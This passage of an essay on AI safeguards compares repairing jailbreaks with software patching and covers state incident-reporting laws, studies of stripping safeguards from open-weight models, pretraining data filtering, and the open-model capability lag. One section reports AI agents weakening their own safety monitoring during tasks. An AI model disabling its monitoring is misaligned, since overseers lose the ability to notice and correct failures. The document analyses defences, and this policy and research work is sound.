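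Governments can also apply pressure. The US government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 deprived Anthropic of its leading product for 19 days, which was at least as strong an incentive as a record label's complaints. But the government acted after a report from Amazon, and most people who find a jailbreak have much less influence.

Incident-reporting laws are a more regular form of pressure. According to KPMG, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about their safety measures and report critical safety incidents to the state.

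California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them less time, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois will give them 72 hours, or 24 if the incident poses an imminent threat to life or safety, according to MS Law Group.

These deadlines are for reporting an incident to the state, so a company could meet them and still take months to fix the problem. Many jailbreaks probably won't count as incidents. KPMG's summary of the definition includes unauthorized access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury. MS Law Group's list for Illinois also includes loss of control of a system and anything that indicates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions might meet that last test, but a jailbreak that produces one mildly harmful answer would not.

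An Illinois law may eventually put more pressure on AI developers to repair their safeguards. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first law to require independent safety audits of leading developers. The audits begin in 2028, and an auditor could ask how long a company took to repair the breaks it knew about.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because Congress is unlikely to pass a law soon. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. But companies can't be sure the standard will last, because the federal government has opposed state regulation of leading AI models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

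Schneier also mentioned liability, but another of his readers pointed out that a company that feared lawsuits might prefer not to issue a patch, because a patch is an admission of a mistake. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had a similar suspicion about AI companies that don't acknowledge jailbreak reports.

AI companies need less incentive to fix flaws than Microsoft did, because their fixes disrupt users less. Schneier described patching as a trade-off for the seller, who weighs how much a flaw annoys users against how much the patch will. Repairing a classifier on a server doesn't annoy most users, as long as the repaired classifier doesn't refuse many more of their harmless requests.

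### When the AI weakens its own safeguards

DRM protects against outside attackers who tamper with the black box. Microsoft never had to worry that the black box itself would interfere with the company's servers. However, an AI agent with permission to change files and settings on a computer may be able to change the settings of its own safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

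This makes the defender's job harder even if nobody is attacking. A company relies on monitoring to notice a break, so if an agent weakens the monitoring, the company might not know that anything needs repair.

The obvious remedy is to keep the protection out of the agent's reach, just as hosted models, unlike DRM, keep it out of the user's reach. A company can run the monitoring on a separate system and give the agent no permission to change it. If the agent gets around that, the company can shut the agent down or withdraw its permissions. Separation is harder when the agent maintains the company's own computers, because that work may require broad permissions.

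### Open weights, where renewal stops

A developer that publishes a model's parameters loses all the advantages a defender has on a server. It can't recall the copies, and, as Tse and colleagues point out, a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it.

Even Windows Media DRM gave Microsoft more control than a developer has over a model that people can download. A customer with an outdated black box still had to come back for a licence to the next song, whereas someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

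A skilled team could also remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download and run, as Tse and colleagues describe. This is the closest AI equivalent of a leaked song, because people who could never have removed the safeguards themselves can use the copy. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, sometimes just by training it further on harmless data.

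Safeguards added after a model's main training rarely withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of alteration on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences against tampering. For every model, at least one alteration raised the harmful compliance score above 0.74 out of 1 while keeping the loss of general ability within the study's 10% limit.

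Developers of such defences often report much better results than independent testers do. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers often claimed their published defences could resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, where each step is one small adjustment to the parameters. When other researchers tested these defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps.

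*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release.

Developers can at least delay publishing a model's parameters, which is irreversible. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first letting vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings and then offering it more widely from servers. It published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a model for others, though three of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI. A staged release gives the developer time to find and repair weaknesses while it still controls every copy, but anything it finds after publication can improve only the next model.

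Responsibility for harmful modifications is also unsettled, according to Tse and colleagues. Under the EU's Code of Practice for AI, a developer of an open model that poses a systemic risk has to track and report serious incidents, and someone who substantially modifies the model may take on its provider's duties. But an anonymous person who publishes an altered model is unlikely to file an incident report and can be hard to identify, as Microsoft's failure to find Viodentia shows.

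### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that can't repair a safeguard after release has to build one that will last. Researchers have concentrated on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, because training a model to refuse doesn't remove that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

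They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think a shortage of good training material may be a bigger obstacle. They used a collection of biology texts and test questions that was part of a project costing more than $200,000, and whose creators deliberately left out the most dangerous information.

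The filter also had to account for the context in which keywords appeared. In the last stage of training, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of documents. Adding a classifier reduced the share removed to 4.96%, since it judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Wrongly removing a document is harder to correct than a false refusal, because a developer can't restore the missing knowledge by changing a threshold.

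Other results are more striking but come from smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and parts of words from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the computing power to match their largest filtered model on medical text. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about one 30th.

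The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are much larger than those tested. But the factor of 7,000 measures how inefficiently a filtered model learns medicine during its original training, not how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford tested retraining directly, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

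Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone.

These figures all depend on the attacks that the researchers tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. How fast a model relearns depends partly on the mathematical form of its parameters, even when that form makes no difference to its answers. Removing information therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly.

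Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for this effect, but conclude that it can still be useful. They tested these models for fewer than 300 steps, so their results don't show whether the advantage would disappear over the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used. Still, the earlier results now seem less certain than they did in 2025.

Even a perfectly filtered model can use dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of defence helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood their strongest attack. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

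Developers of open biology models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins. But researchers had not yet measured how well filtering resists tampering in biology models of different sizes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to restore the missing abilities after release.

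Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. But it isn't renewable, because the developer has to anticipate every danger before training begins. If a developer discovers a month after release that the filter missed an important set of documents, it can't patch the copies people already have.

### How long a hosted safeguard matters

Once an open model can do what a hosted model does, attackers have less reason to break the hosted model's safeguards. The lag between them therefore limits how long those safeguards can keep an ability out of attackers' hands. Researchers have measured it in several ways:

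| Measured by | When | Subject | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The two organizations use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the lag in hacking grew or shrank between July and October. The choice of test can greatly change the estimated lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they can see, so the longer estimate may be closer to the real gap in ability.

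AISI's result comes mainly from GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI warned that this result doesn't predict when open models will match the much larger improvements that closed models made in April 2026.

The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly slowed AISI's tests.

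Suppose an open model matches a hosted one after six months, or about 183 days, and attackers have a working jailbreak for the hosted model 10% of the time. The safeguards then protect the hosted model's new ability for about 165 of those days. Repairing breaks fast enough to cut the 10% to 3% would add about 13 days of protection. If the open model instead arrived a month later, that would add about 27 days, even with no improvement in repairs.

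This calculation treats every exposed day as equally harmful, which may be wrong for an attacker who needs only one exploit. It also assumes attackers can use an open model as soon as it appears. Running and retraining the largest models takes expertise and expensive equipment, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk to come mainly from well-funded groups at first. The risk spreads as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer caught up with the leading models within a year.

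Defenders can use the lag to prepare, and they can also use the open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

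Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The months before an open model catches up most help organizations that can repair their systems quickly. A hospital that needs a year to replace its software could still be exposed when the open model arrives, even if the hosted model's safeguards held until then.
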